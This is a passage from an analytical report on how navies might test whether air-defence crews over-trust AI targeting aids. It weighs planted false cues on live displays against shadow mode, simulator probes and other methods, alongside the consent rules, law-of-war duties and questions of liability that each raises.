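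Independent logs would record every planted cue on equipment that the testers could not alter, but they would help only if somebody read them. GAO found several tests in which system logs had recorded the intruders' activity but the operators never looked. In another test, the intrusion alarm was correct, but it was always red and the operators had stopped noticing it. Software could compare each planted cue with its signed order and raise an alarm only when there was no match. It would have to do so within seconds, because a missile could hit the ship long before an investigator found the discrepancy.

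Recent American guidance supports many of these controls but does not settle how to apply them to a covert test. The Department of War's document covers the power supply to a weapon system but not its internal targeting or firing systems, for which the department plans separate guidance. In April 2026 the US civilian cybersecurity agency and its partners published a guide to protecting control systems (CISA, 2026). It stresses knowing what equipment one has, securing its supply chain and controlling who can use it. A navy that followed this advice would list the test unit as a possible way into the system, even when the unit was switched off.

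The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) covers managing cybersecurity risk in military AI systems. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* requires a defence policy that covers tampering with AI models, supply-chain attacks and security throughout a system's life. A planted label would need its own protection, because the test function can change the label after the model has produced it, and a check that the model was intact would not detect the change.

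An independent office should try to break these controls before anyone relies on them. The Pentagon's operational testing office now has less capacity for such work. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that staff cuts since May 2025 limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight of weapon systems.

### Who may know about a test

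Telling fewer people about a test makes it more realistic but less safe, because anyone who hasn't been told might react to it. Advance notice helped NORAD's users recognise stray test data in March 1980, but similar notice would soon expose a covert programme. Suppose each person who knows the schedule has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent with five people and 87 percent with 200. Even a remark to a friend aboard would be enough to spoil the test, whether or not it reached an enemy.

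A force could limit who knows which tracks are tests by keeping the list at a small headquarters desk. Other units could ask the desk about a track only after receiving an alarming report about it. The desk would itself become a target, because a forged answer could persuade a headquarters to ignore a real attack. Other units should therefore treat every track as real until they receive an authenticated answer. If the desk's communications failed, fighters might take off for nothing, but nobody would dismiss a real missile as a test.

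Allied ships make this harder. The British *Defender* and the Dutch *Evertsen* were in Odessa together. If a British crew under test reported an airliner as hostile, a Dutch ship nearby would need to know that the report was false, so Britain would have to give a foreign navy access to the list of planted cues.

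## Consent, command responsibility and the law

A military commander can order a crew to take part in a drill but not in an experiment. Whether planting a false cue counts as a drill or an experiment depends largely on how the tester intends to use the results.

### Quality control, training or research

Part 219 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", even if it belongs to a programme with another purpose. A person becomes a research subject when an investigator collects information about him through an intervention, which can include manipulating his surroundings. Changing a label on an operator's screen to see how he responds easily fits that description, so whether the test counts as research depends on whether the tester is seeking generalizable knowledge.

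A captain is training his crew if he plants an error to find out whether his own watch needs practice and then explains it to them. A navy is doing quality control, as Houston's laboratory does with its hidden cases, if it plants errors every month and uses the results only to manage its crews. A trial that gives planted cues to some crews and not to others, to learn whether planting improves checking, is research because its conclusion is meant to apply to crews in general.

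The Pentagon's detailed rules for research on human subjects are in DoD Instruction 3216.02, whose latest change took effect in July 2025. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A*, a guide for researchers who work with the military, lists activities that the instruction does not treat as such research. A planting programme might qualify as an operational test, a compliance check or an internal evaluation, though none fits perfectly.

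The U.S. Code defines an operational test as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether weapons or equipment are effective and suitable for typical military users. A planted cue tests the user rather than the equipment. A navy could argue that it also tests the aid, because an aid is effective only if its users catch its mistakes, but this is less convincing when the aid passed its tests years ago and the programme still scores crews.

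Compliance checks include drug tests and network monitoring. Planted cues would fit this category better if standing orders told crews to compare every hostile label with the aircraft's route and transponder code, because the test would then check whether crews followed orders. An internal evaluation must be done only to assess a military programme, and only the officials who run or oversee that programme may use the results. If the navy told a university that studies complacency how often crews caught the planted cues, it could lose the exclusion for internal evaluations.

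Part 219 also has a broader exclusion, for "authorized operational activities" in support of defence, and lets each agency decide which activities qualify. The head of the agency makes the final decision on what the rules cover, but must respect the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethical principles for research. A ship's captain could not decide this himself. According to Michigan State University, when the Pentagon conducts the work itself, only designated federal officials may decide whether it is research on human subjects.

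These rules give forces an awkward incentive to plant cues routinely without first testing whether they help, because a proper trial probably requires everyone's consent and routine use may not require anyone's.

### Consent under orders

Section 980 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars the Pentagon from funding research on a human being as an experimental subject unless that person has given informed consent in advance. The Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement only for a project to develop a medical product the armed forces need and that may directly benefit the subject. A decision aid isn't a medical product, so the Secretary could not waive consent for an experiment that plants false cues.

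Civilian researchers have more freedom because an ethics board can let them withhold information from their subjects if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. Boards approve much psychological research involving deception on this basis. Even without section 980, a military tester would struggle to meet that standard. Minimal risk means no more than the risk of daily life or a routine examination, and the Pentagon's instruction does not count the ordinary dangers of military duty as daily life. The tester therefore couldn't argue that a false label adds little to the danger of serving on a warship.

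Federal rules also exempt some brief and harmless behavioural studies from most requirements. According to the text reproduced by Oregon State University, researchers cannot use this exemption if they deceive people about the nature or purpose of the study, unless those people agreed to this beforehand. The researchers must also have no reason to expect that anyone will find the study offensive or embarrassing, and a crew that fell for a false hostile label might well feel more than embarrassment.

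Consent to deception in advance is still a useful idea. Before a deployment, crew members could consent to a study in which some of the labels they see over the next six months will be false. Airport screeners know about as much, and the false bombs still test them. But a crew works as a team, so one refusal would stop the test for that crew or force the captain to rearrange the watch. If 15 people share the picture and each has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all 15 agree is only 46 percent. The crews that agreed unanimously might also be unusually confident ones.

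A sailor may also find it hard to refuse his captain. The Pentagon's instruction forbids anyone in the chain of command to influence subordinates' decisions about taking part, or to be present when researchers recruit them and seek their consent. If the risk is more than minimal and researchers recruit people in a group, an independent ombudsperson must attend and check that they present participation as voluntary. If someone could lose a security clearance or a duty by taking part, the consent form must explain this. But researchers also need the command's approval. On the destroyer, the captain might approve the study, leave the room while researchers recruited his sailors, and then find out who had refused when he had to change the watch list.

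Individual services can add requirements. The U.S. Air Force's 2024 supplement to the instruction, *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards*, has a new section on artificial intelligence.

Canada distinguishes research from quality control in much the same way. Its national policy on research ethics, the Tri-Council Policy Statement, does not treat quality assurance or performance reviews as research when an organisation uses them exclusively for assessment, management or improvement. The policy differs on deception, because it lets an ethics board approve deception without full consent if the risk is minimal and other conditions are met. A Canadian trial of planted cues in a simulator might qualify. A trial on a live watch would raise the same question about minimal risk as it would in the United States.

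Consent rules in both countries protect the people being studied. The airliner's passengers would suffer most if the test went wrong, but they are not research subjects, and nobody would ask for their consent.

### False target information and the duty of precaution

The law of armed conflict does not yet apply on a peacetime watch. The most relevant rule for the destroyer is Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

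In an armed conflict, the main treaty text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. It requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all their operations. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and take all feasible precautions to minimise incidental harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The Protocol defines attacks to include defensive violence, so a missile battery that fires at an incoming aircraft is attacking it. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", which may be slightly less demanding.

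More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, Canada and most other NATO members. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but have not ratified it, so customary law bound them in this year's war. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in its 2005 study of customary law that the core duties in Article 57 bind every state. The United States accepts a customary duty to take feasible precautions, but not every detail of the Protocol. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

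It is hard to see how a force could give an attacking crew false target information and still comply with the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. The force would be deliberately making verification harder when it could have left the correct label on the screen. The duty to cancel an attack also applies, because the safety observer knows from the start that the "hostile" aircraft is an airliner. If the crew begins an attack, he is legally obliged to stop it, so the test can be lawful only if the false cue is withdrawn in time.

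Defenders of testing can answer that the duties to verify and to cancel apply to attacks, and that no attack occurs if the weapon block and the observer work as intended. They can also argue that Article 57 is a reason to test. Forces rely on a human check to satisfy the duty to verify, and if crews accept the aid's output without question, much of that verification does not happen. A commander who has never found out whether his crews check would struggle to show that he is doing everything feasible.

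This argument is persuasive for testing in general, but much less so for testing during an attack. What is feasible depends partly on the alternatives, and a force that could learn nearly as much on a quiet watch or in a simulator could hardly justify exposing civilians to the extra risk. The test may protect civilians in later attacks, but it endangers those near the target now. Article 57 applies to each attack separately, so a force can't make up for careless verification in one attack by being more careful in later ones.

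The legal problem differs with the kind of cue. A false "hostile" label on a civilian aircraft is the hardest to defend. A synthetic target over empty sea is easier to defend, although a missile fired at it might hit something real, as in 2003. Withholding an alert about an enemy missile doesn't endanger the enemy, but Article 58 also requires a state to protect civilians under its own control, as far as feasible, from the dangers of military operations. Suppressing a warning about a missile heading for a city would be very hard to reconcile with that duty.

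None of these precautions is meant to protect a state's own combatants. An attack on a friendly aircraft such as the Tornado would mainly raise questions of national law.

### Who would answer for the harm

Suppose the destroyer's weapon block fails and the crew shoots down the airliner. The crew fired, but the tester wrote the false label and a commander approved it.

The crew would have a strong defence against a criminal charge. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, an honest mistake of fact is a defence when it removes the required intent. The statute binds Britain but not the United States. The crew might still face discipline for negligence, though a navy would find it awkward to punish sailors for believing false information it had deliberately given them. A court could see exactly what the crew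 had overlooked from the tester's note of the evidence against the label.

The tester is in a worse position because he knew the cue was false. If he reasonably trusted a weapon block that had passed its tests, he may have committed no crime. If he failed to check the launcher's mode or let the test run too long, American military law could treat this as dereliction of duty or, in a grave enough case, involuntary manslaughter. If he knew the block had failed, saw the crew prepare to fire and did nothing, that would be far more serious.

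The doctrine of command responsibility fits the approving commander poorly, because it makes a superior answerable for failing to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes, and a deceived crew may have committed none. He would more likely answer for his own decision to approve a dangerous test. The results could also count against him. If a commander learns that his crews accept half of all false hostile labels and changes nothing, he will find it hard to argue that the next mistaken attack was unforeseeable, so some commanders may prefer not to test.

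The state can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. The ship's system recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. Nobody was court-martialled, but in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability. The crew's error was unplanned, and a government that had created the false label itself would find it much harder to present its payment as goodwill.

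Service members who were hurt, or their families, would have a much better chance in British courts than in American ones. Since *Feres v. United States* in 1950, American troops have generally been unable to sue their government for injuries that arise from their service. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court allowed claims to proceed over a British tank that had fired on another in Iraq in 2003. The claimants blamed the Ministry of Defence for inadequate identification equipment and training, and the majority declined to extend combat immunity to decisions made well away from the fighting. Officials who design a planting programme would also be making decisions away from the fighting, so they could not count on that immunity.

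An approval order should name the person responsible for stopping the test and the officer who accepted the remaining risk. Otherwise, each person involved could plausibly claim to have relied on someone else.

### Official policy on aids already in service

The January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in American weapon systems. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must train operators to understand what a system can and can't do, and retest it after significant changes. The directive covers targeting aids that are part of a weapon system, such as Patriot's classification software, but applies less clearly to a separate planning platform such as Maven.

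DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires testers to evaluate the people who use a system along with the system itself, and calls for evaluation to continue after fielding because the software and its surroundings can change. Britain's JSP 936, from November 2024, likewise calls for monitoring throughout a system's life and for attention to how far users trust it. It also has defence organisations appoint senior officers responsible for their use of AI.

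None of these three documents appears to mention planted cues. The general requirement to monitor systems after fielding is a reason to find out whether operators still check their decision aids, and planting cues is one way to do so. But adding software that can change a target's label and block a launch is a significant change to a weapon system, so under Directive 3000.09 the software would have to go through testing before anyone used it on a live watch.

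The European Union has more explicit rules on human oversight, but its AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An aid that a navy shared with a civilian coastguard could still come under the Act for its civilian work. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk civilian systems to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some uses of biometric identification, it also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

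Even these duties do not require evidence that overseers catch errors. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, particularly if auditors accept a justification made up afterwards. The military documents have the same gap. A force could satisfy them with a training certificate and a clear display without knowing whether anyone on watch compares the label with the radar picture.

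## Shadow-mode analysis, simulator refreshers and other substitutes

A force can learn a good deal about how its crews use their aids without putting anything false on a live display. It can run an aid without showing anyone its output, study the records of ordinary watches, plant errors in a simulator, ask crews for their own judgement before they see the aid's, or pass some of their cases to another crew. None of these fully replaces a planted cue, but some measure things that a planted cue cannot.

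### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new or updated aid receives the ship's live data, but the crew does not see its output. The crew works as before, and investigators later compare the aid's stored labels with what the crew did. Hospitals test diagnostic AI this way. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system in Britain's health service that analysed chest X-rays without showing radiologists its findings. Researchers reviewed the findings afterwards, so the system's mistakes could not affect patients' care.

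Suppose a destroyer's crew sorts 1,000 aircraft into hostile and not hostile, while a new aid sorts the same aircraft without showing the crew its answers. They disagree on 50. Using flight plans and other ships' recordings, investigators find that the crew was wrong on 40 of these and the aid on 10. The investigators must also check some of the 950 aircraft on which the two agreed, because both could have made the same mistake. They check one in five at random, find one shared error, and estimate that there were about five in all. With so small a sample, the true number could be anywhere from one to about 25.

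| | Crew right | Crew wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aid right | 945 | 40 |
| Aid wrong | 10 | 5 |

The aid was therefore wrong about 1.5 percent of the aircraft and the crew about 4.5 percent. But the table doesn't show what the crew would do if it saw the aid's labels. A crew that accepted every label would make the aid's 15 errors, and a crew that ignored the aid would still make 45. A crew that always knew when to trust the aid would make only the five errors that the crew and the aid had in common. All three crews would have produced the same table. The commander has a good reason to install the aid, since even accepting every label would cut the number of errors by two-thirds. He still can't tell from the table whether the crew, once it sees the labels, would catch the ten aid errors that it avoided on its own.

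In a laboratory experiment, people's unaided skill was a poor guide to how they would handle bad advice. Participants in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system and had to find the cause of each fault. Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed the faults, and a fourth group of 14 worked without one. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid got one wrong. Thirteen of the 14 people without an aid identified that fault correctly, but 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed its wrong advice. A shadow trial would not have revealed those 18 mistakes, because it would have measured only how people performed without the aid.

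Medical researchers recognise this limit. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, silent deployment can test an AI's accuracy, speed and technical reliability on incoming cases, but cannot directly establish whether it saves pathologists any work. *TRIAGE* leaves the effect on clinicians' decisions to trials in which they see the output. The chest X-ray researchers saw it as an advantage that their design eliminated the risk of automation bias. This protects patients, but the trial cannot measure deference to the aid because nobody can defer to it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes six stages for introducing an AI that helps choose heart drugs. Silent evaluation is the third, and studies of how clinicians use the system come later.

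A shadow trial also measures unaided skill only if the crew has no aid. Most crews already have some aid, so the trial would compare the new software with the crew and its old software together. Even a true measure of unaided skill can go out of date once the new aid is in use. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study at several centres in which doctors working without AI found a type of precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of procedures before AI assistance was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort might explain some of the fall.

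A shadow trial carries a small risk. The hidden aid might detect a missile that the crew has missed, and if nobody is watching its output, the warning is lost. The crew would still be no worse off than before the trial, unlike a crew that relies on its aid and has a cue withheld. An observer could pass on urgent warnings but would have to judge an untested aid's alerts in real time. A navy would also have to decide for itself which disagreements between the aid and the crew to investigate and who should settle them. It may find no standard procedure to borrow from medicine, since a review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare.

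### Records of real use

Once an aid is in service, its console can record how long each decision takes, which evidence the operator opens and whether he overrides the aid. These records describe work with real consequences, and collecting them need not disturb the crew.

They are most useful if somebody has worked out beforehand what an operator should look at. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey did this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, using an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation. Their 23 engineering students had to click on a reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. The researchers listed the readings needed to verify each of the aid's diagnoses and calculated what share of them each student opened. To measure how much the students relied on the aid to alert them to faults, the researchers counted how many readings the students opened in the two minutes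 before a fault, when the aid was reporting nothing wrong.

In this experiment, students who later caught a false diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings while the aid was still giving correct diagnoses. Those who accepted the false diagnosis had opened only 49 percent. A commander with similar records of routine work might not need to wait for the aid to fail before finding a crew that had stopped checking it.

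The records were much less useful in the 2012 experiment, where participants opened an average of 93.5 percent of the readings they needed. Of the 18 who followed the wrong advice, 11 had opened every necessary reading. While the aid was right, they had spent as long on each reading as everyone else. The two groups differed only when the aid was wrong, because people who caught the error then spent longer than usual on each reading. Records can therefore identify operators who don't open the evidence, but if a standing order made everyone open it, the records would no longer show who was thinking about it.

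In *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 11 of 88 participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and five of those 11 had opened all the evidence against it. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had made the decision and asked about the readings. Four of the five seemed to have looked at the screen without taking in what was on it. A force could use this technique by occasionally asking an operator, just after an ordinary decision, what the aircraft's height and transponder code had been. A single wrong answer would mean little, because he might have read them properly and then forgotten. The commander would have reason to worry if the operator could hardly ever remember them.

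The number of overrides means little unless someone knows which recommendations were wrong, and investigators are more likely to check the ones the crew rejected than the ones it accepted without incident.

This can badly distort the result. In the invented force of 100 crews, the aids make about 1,040 real errors a year. Suppose crews catch 832 of them and accept the other 208. If investigators review every rejected recommendation but only a tenth of the accepted ones, they will find all 832 caught errors but only about 21 of the accepted ones. The catch rate will appear to be 98 percent when it is 80. If they choose the accepted recommendations at random, they can correct for this by multiplying the 21 by ten. But if crews also reject 5 percent of correct advice, investigators would have to review about 19,700 accepted recommendations to find those 21 errors. Even then, chance could put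 their estimate of the catch rate anywhere from about 74 to 87 percent.

For some cases, nobody will ever know the right answer. Pathologists, who often disagree with one another, can use a consensus of experts, further laboratory tests or the patient's later health as a standard. A navy can usually identify an airliner from its flight plan, but it may never identify a faint sonar contact that disappears. If investigators leave out the unresolved cases, they probably leave out the hardest ones, which makes the crew look better than it is. They should also judge each case before they see the aid's label, or they may defer to it as the crew did.

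### Wrong advice in a simulator

A refresher course could include simulator probes, which are planted cues in a declared training session. A crew might spend two hours with realistic air traffic and an aid that is wrong only once or twice. The instructor can hear what the crew says, see which evidence it consults and let a mistake continue to the launch command. Afterwards he can replay the mistake and point out the evidence the crew overlooked.

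In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested training in which a decision aid occasionally failed, using a process-control simulation with 24 participants. Trainees who experienced these failures were significantly less complacent afterwards, meaning they did more to verify the aid's advice, but the training did not eliminate complacency. Participants who followed false advice also tended to check least.

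Seeing the aid fail seems to teach people more than a warning does. Reichenbach and colleagues told all their participants that the aid was imperfect and to verify every diagnosis before accepting it. Half of them, 44 people, then saw it give a wrong diagnosis early in the session. When it later gave another, two of them followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. For the rest of the session, which lasted up to two hours, people who had seen the early failure also opened more of the evidence.

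Training with one kind of aid failure may not prepare people for another. Bahner and colleagues trained some students with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and only told the rest that it might fail. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18 percent of the students who had experienced misses failed to notice, compared with 80 percent of the others. By the second missed fault the difference had almost vanished, because the others had learned from the first. When the aid then gave a false diagnosis, about three-quarters of the students followed it, and the training made no difference. In an earlier experiment by members of the same group, training with false diagnoses made people verify diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

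A crew would therefore need practice both with wrong labels and with objects the aid fails to report. An instructor can safely withhold a missile alert in a simulator, whereas withholding one on a live watch is the hardest kind of planted cue to justify.

### How long the training lasts

Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the same day as the training and did not follow them into a job. In another experiment, 45 people practised for three and a half hours with an aid that was either reliable, prone to misses or prone to wrong diagnoses. They returned a week later for a three-hour test, during which the differences in trust created by the training disappeared. Those trained with the miss-prone aid were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. In a third experiment, with 40 people, training with a perfect aid or with one that was right only half the time had little effect on later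 performance. So the benefit of seeing an aid fail may last for hours, but there is little evidence that it lasts for months.

More is known about the loss of skill in general. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles. The loss rose from almost nothing immediately after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. It was greater for cognitive tasks and those that demand accuracy than for physical tasks, which suggests that skill at judging a radar track is especially likely to fade. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which analysed 457 reports, cautioned that earlier reviews had relied on a modest number of studies, mostly with short gaps between training and testing. It covers skills that involve movement, so it doesn't directly show how long a habit of doubt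 lasts either.

An operator can also remember how to check a label but stop bothering. Unlike a skill, which fades with disuse, the habit of checking may fade because the aid keeps being right, and an annual refresher does nothing about that during the rest of the year. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Later results from Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that experience of automation failures can make the bias less common, at least for a while.

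A force could make refreshers short and frequent by putting them on ordinary computers. *The Extended Echo Ranging Aural and Visual Support Trainer* (Coon, Ross and colleagues, 1997) describes a US Navy program for aircrew who listen for submarine echoes. The program had 500 sounds, recorded in sea tests around the world, and ran on more than 460 computers. In each test, the operator marked eight sounds as target or non-target. Seven or eight correct answers raised the operator's level and five or fewer lowered it, so an operator who guessed would move up only about once in 28 tests.

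The program chose five of the eight sounds to match the operator's level, two from tests he had taken before, and one at random from the whole collection. Operators of every level heard the random sounds, so the developers could use the results to estimate how hard each sound was. A force could collect its aids' known mistakes in the same way, including the ten from the destroyer's shadow trial, and learn how hard each one is to catch. Commanders could then fairly compare crews that had faced different errors. But half the Navy's sounds were targets, far more than on a long quiet watch, and the trainer gave the operators no advice to reject. A version for decision aids would need to mix a great many correct labels with the wrong ones.

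### Whether crews check more when they know it is a test

A crew in a simulator knows that someone is watching and that something will probably go wrong. If the crew catches every false label, the commander learns that it can check its aid, but not whether it usually does. This is the main argument for planting cues in live operations instead.

The objection is weaker for crews that fail, because a crew that accepts a false label in a test is unlikely to be more careful on an ordinary night. Participants in the spacecraft experiments knew that researchers were watching and that the aid could be wrong, yet many followed its bad advice. They also had other work to do, such as recording carbon dioxide levels every minute. A simulator probe can therefore expose complacency if it keeps the crew busy enough.

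Some people take a simulation less seriously than real work. In tests by Wylie and Mackie in 1972, sonar operators distinguished targets from noise better when they believed the recordings came from real operations against Soviet submarines. A simulator score may therefore be too low because nothing is at stake, or too high because the crew expects an error.

One way to reduce the first problem is to leave wrong advice out of most sessions, so that crews can't assume an exercise will contain a mistake. Another is to hold the exercise without notice on the crew's own console. An officer would arrive during a watch, hand responsibility for the real picture to another ship or a second team, and announce that the console was now in training mode. The crew would have its usual equipment and usual fatigue, with no chance to revise the night before. It would know that the aircraft on the screen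 were simulated, but not whether the aid's labels were right.

This is safer than a covert test because everyone knows that the picture is false, and anyone who sees a problem can say so. But a console may not be in the mode its operator thinks it is in, as when a Taiwanese ship fired a missile by accident in 2016. Technicians should therefore disconnect the weapons before the session, so it can be held only when and where the ship can do without them. A ship on patrol under threat could seldom spare its weapons or its crew.

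The force could then compare the exercise with records from ordinary watches. Suppose a crew looks up the transponder code for 95 percent of hostile labels in training but only 40 percent on real watches, and the tracks are equally easy to judge in both. The commander would have good evidence that the crew behaves differently when it knows it is being examined, and no one would have put a false label on a live display. If both figures were 95 percent, the commander would know less, because the crew might be looking up the code on watch without thinking about it.

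### Reactor operators and airline pilots

Nuclear power and commercial aviation have both had to decide how people should practise for emergencies that nobody can safely create at work. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Title 10*, the American government's online edition of its regulations on energy, requires every licensed reactor operator to complete a requalification programme lasting no more than two years, followed promptly by the next. Operators must pass a written examination and an annual operating test.

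Unless the regulator has approved a different training plan, nuclear plant operators must practise some events every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years. The two-year events include failed nuclear instruments and faults in an automatic control system that affects the reaction. These two are the closest equivalents to a misleading decision aid. Operators may use a simulator for whatever they cannot practise at the plant. They can also rehearse an emergency at the real control panel by discussing what they would do, without having to touch the controls.

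A destroyer's captain could use that method by pointing to an airliner on the live display and asking the operator what he would look at if the aid labelled it hostile. Nothing false appears on the screen, and the operator has to name the evidence himself. His answer would show whether he knows what to check, but not whether he checks it when nobody asks.

The nuclear rules require regular work as well as tests. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. If he falls short, he needs 40 hours under supervision before he can return. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the regulator, also aim to observe both the control room and requalification training every quarter, though they can postpone a visit.

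Airlines work under a more explicit ban. Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, which sets international standards for operating aircraft, requires airlines to ensure that nobody simulates an emergency or an abnormal situation while passengers or cargo are aboard. The European Union has a similar rule for commercial flights. A captain on such a flight therefore can't shut down an engine to test the co-pilot, even if the co-pilot is told that it is an exercise. Pilots practise such failures in simulators or on flights without passengers.

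The comparison with aviation counts against planted cues, because a false hostile label on an airliner creates an abnormal situation that involves the airliner's passengers as well as the ship's crew. Airport screeners also face false bombs while protecting airline passengers, and some regulators require the practice, but a screener who falls for one only delays a bag. The aviation ban makes sense where a mistaken response could kill people and a good simulator is available, and both conditions often apply to an air-defence crew.

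Neither profession has found a way to measure everyday vigilance. Airline pilots in the United States must make three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft every 90 days, but that rule doesn't measure how closely they watch the automation. Gan and Gan report that government auditors found in 2016 that the aviation regulator was poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew by hand. They also cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted skill at a manual landing approach better than total experience did. Regular practice therefore seems worth requiring.

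### Asking for the crew's judgement first

A console could prompt an operator to label an aircraft, then show him the aid's label, then take his final decision. Unlike a shadow trial, a record of all three could show when an operator abandoned a correct judgement after seeing the aid's advice.

Suppose the invented force does this with 5 percent of its recommendations, or 10,400 a year. At the aid's natural error rate, about 52 of these will be wrong. If operators' first judgements are right in 47 of those cases and they switch to the aid's label in 14 of the 47, bad advice has overturned 30 percent of their correct judgements. The method also records when the aid helps. If operators are wrong at first in 10 percent of the cases where the aid is right, good advice could correct them in 1,035 cases, and they might accept it in 900.

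Investigators would need to settle only the cases in which the operator and the aid initially disagreed, about 1,080 instead of 10,400, because advice cannot change the mind of someone who already agrees with it. Repeating the exercise every year would also show whether operators' unaided judgement was getting worse, as the doctors' may have.

Asking operators for a first judgement changes how they work. An operator who has already given an answer may defend it, whereas one who sees the aid's label first may never form an opinion. The teachers in the *EduPanel* experiment gave their own scores before they saw the AI's, and they changed few of them whether or not the AI was right. The force might therefore underestimate how readily crews defer to the aid on an ordinary watch. It could make the test match normal practice by asking for a first judgement on every track that isn't urgent. If each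 answer took ten seconds, a crew that receives 2,080 recommendations a year would spend less than six hours a year answering.

The method does not suit urgent warnings. Hiding a correct missile warning for ten seconds withholds a cue, if only briefly, and the Patriot crew in 2003 had only about a minute to decide. The console would have to show the aid's label immediately for any object that could reach the ship soon. Its estimate of which objects those are could be wrong, so it should also show the label immediately in doubtful cases. The method also cannot test whether an operator would have found an object without an alert, because a question about a track reveals that something is there.

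### Giving the same cases to a second crew

A second crew could review a sample of the first crew's tracks, from recordings or on a shared display ashore, seeing the radar picture but not the first crew's decisions. If the second crew does not see the aid's labels either, a disagreement may reveal a case in which the first crew deferred to the aid's mistake. A researcher could also show the labels to a randomly chosen half of the reviewing crews. Any consistent difference between the two halves would show how much the labels influence crews' judgments of the same real cases.

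Two crews can also help to estimate how many errors both of them missed, with a formula that ecologists use to count animals:

total errors ≈ errors found by the first crew × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both

Suppose reviewing crews examine a tenth of the invented force's tracks, and that sample contains 104 of the aids' errors. The first crews and the reviewers each catch 83 errors, and 66 of these are the same. Multiplying 83 by 83 and dividing by 66 gives about 104, the true total. The calculation assumes that an error the first crews miss is no more likely than any other to be missed by the reviewers. If misleading radar data tends to fool both groups, each might still catch 83 errors, but 78 of these might be the same. The formula would then give a total of about 88, and the first crews would seem to have caught 94 percent of the errors when they had caught 80 percent.

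The method ties up a reviewing crew that could be standing a watch of its own. Reviewers may also be rested, unhurried and aware that they are reviewing, so a case they find easy might have been hard for the first crew. Reviewers who work live can warn the first crew about a mistake, but that crew may then relax because someone else is looking, as office workers apparently did when they felt their company was protecting them from bad emails.

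### The methods compared

These methods work better in combination. A shadow trial collects real errors that an instructor can use in a simulator, and records of ordinary watches help show whether a crew behaves in the simulator as it does at sea. The ratings in the table are judgements and assume an air-defence crew on a warship.

| Method | What it measures | Realism | Danger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
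| Planted cues in live operations | Whether a crew accepts false advice during real work | Very high, unless the crew recognises the tests | High if a cue escapes or a real threat arrives | High: special software, observers and safety tests |
| Shadow mode | The aid's errors and the crew's performance without it | Real cases, but no advice to accept or reject | Very low, though a useful warning may go unseen | Moderate: investigators must settle disagreements |
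| Records of real use | Evidence opened, decision times and overrides, plus the catch rate where the truth is known | Complete | Very low, unless an enemy steals the records | Low to collect, high to review |
| Simulator probes | Whether a crew can reject false advice, and what it does if it fails | Moderate: the crew knows it is an exercise | Very low | Moderate to high: simulators, instructors and crew time |
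| Unannounced sessions in declared training mode | The same as simulator probes, without time to prepare | Fairly high: real equipment and normal fatigue | Low if technicians disconnect the weapons | Moderate: someone else must take the watch |
| Discussion at the live console | Whether an operator knows what to check | Low: the error is imaginary | Low, apart from distraction | Very low |
| Judgement before advice | Unaided judgement, and how often advice changes it for better or worse | High, but the question alters the routine | Low for slow tracks, high for urgent ones | Low to moderate |
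| Second crew | Disagreements, and an estimate of errors that both crews missed | Real cases under calmer conditions | Low, though the first crew may relax | High in crew time |
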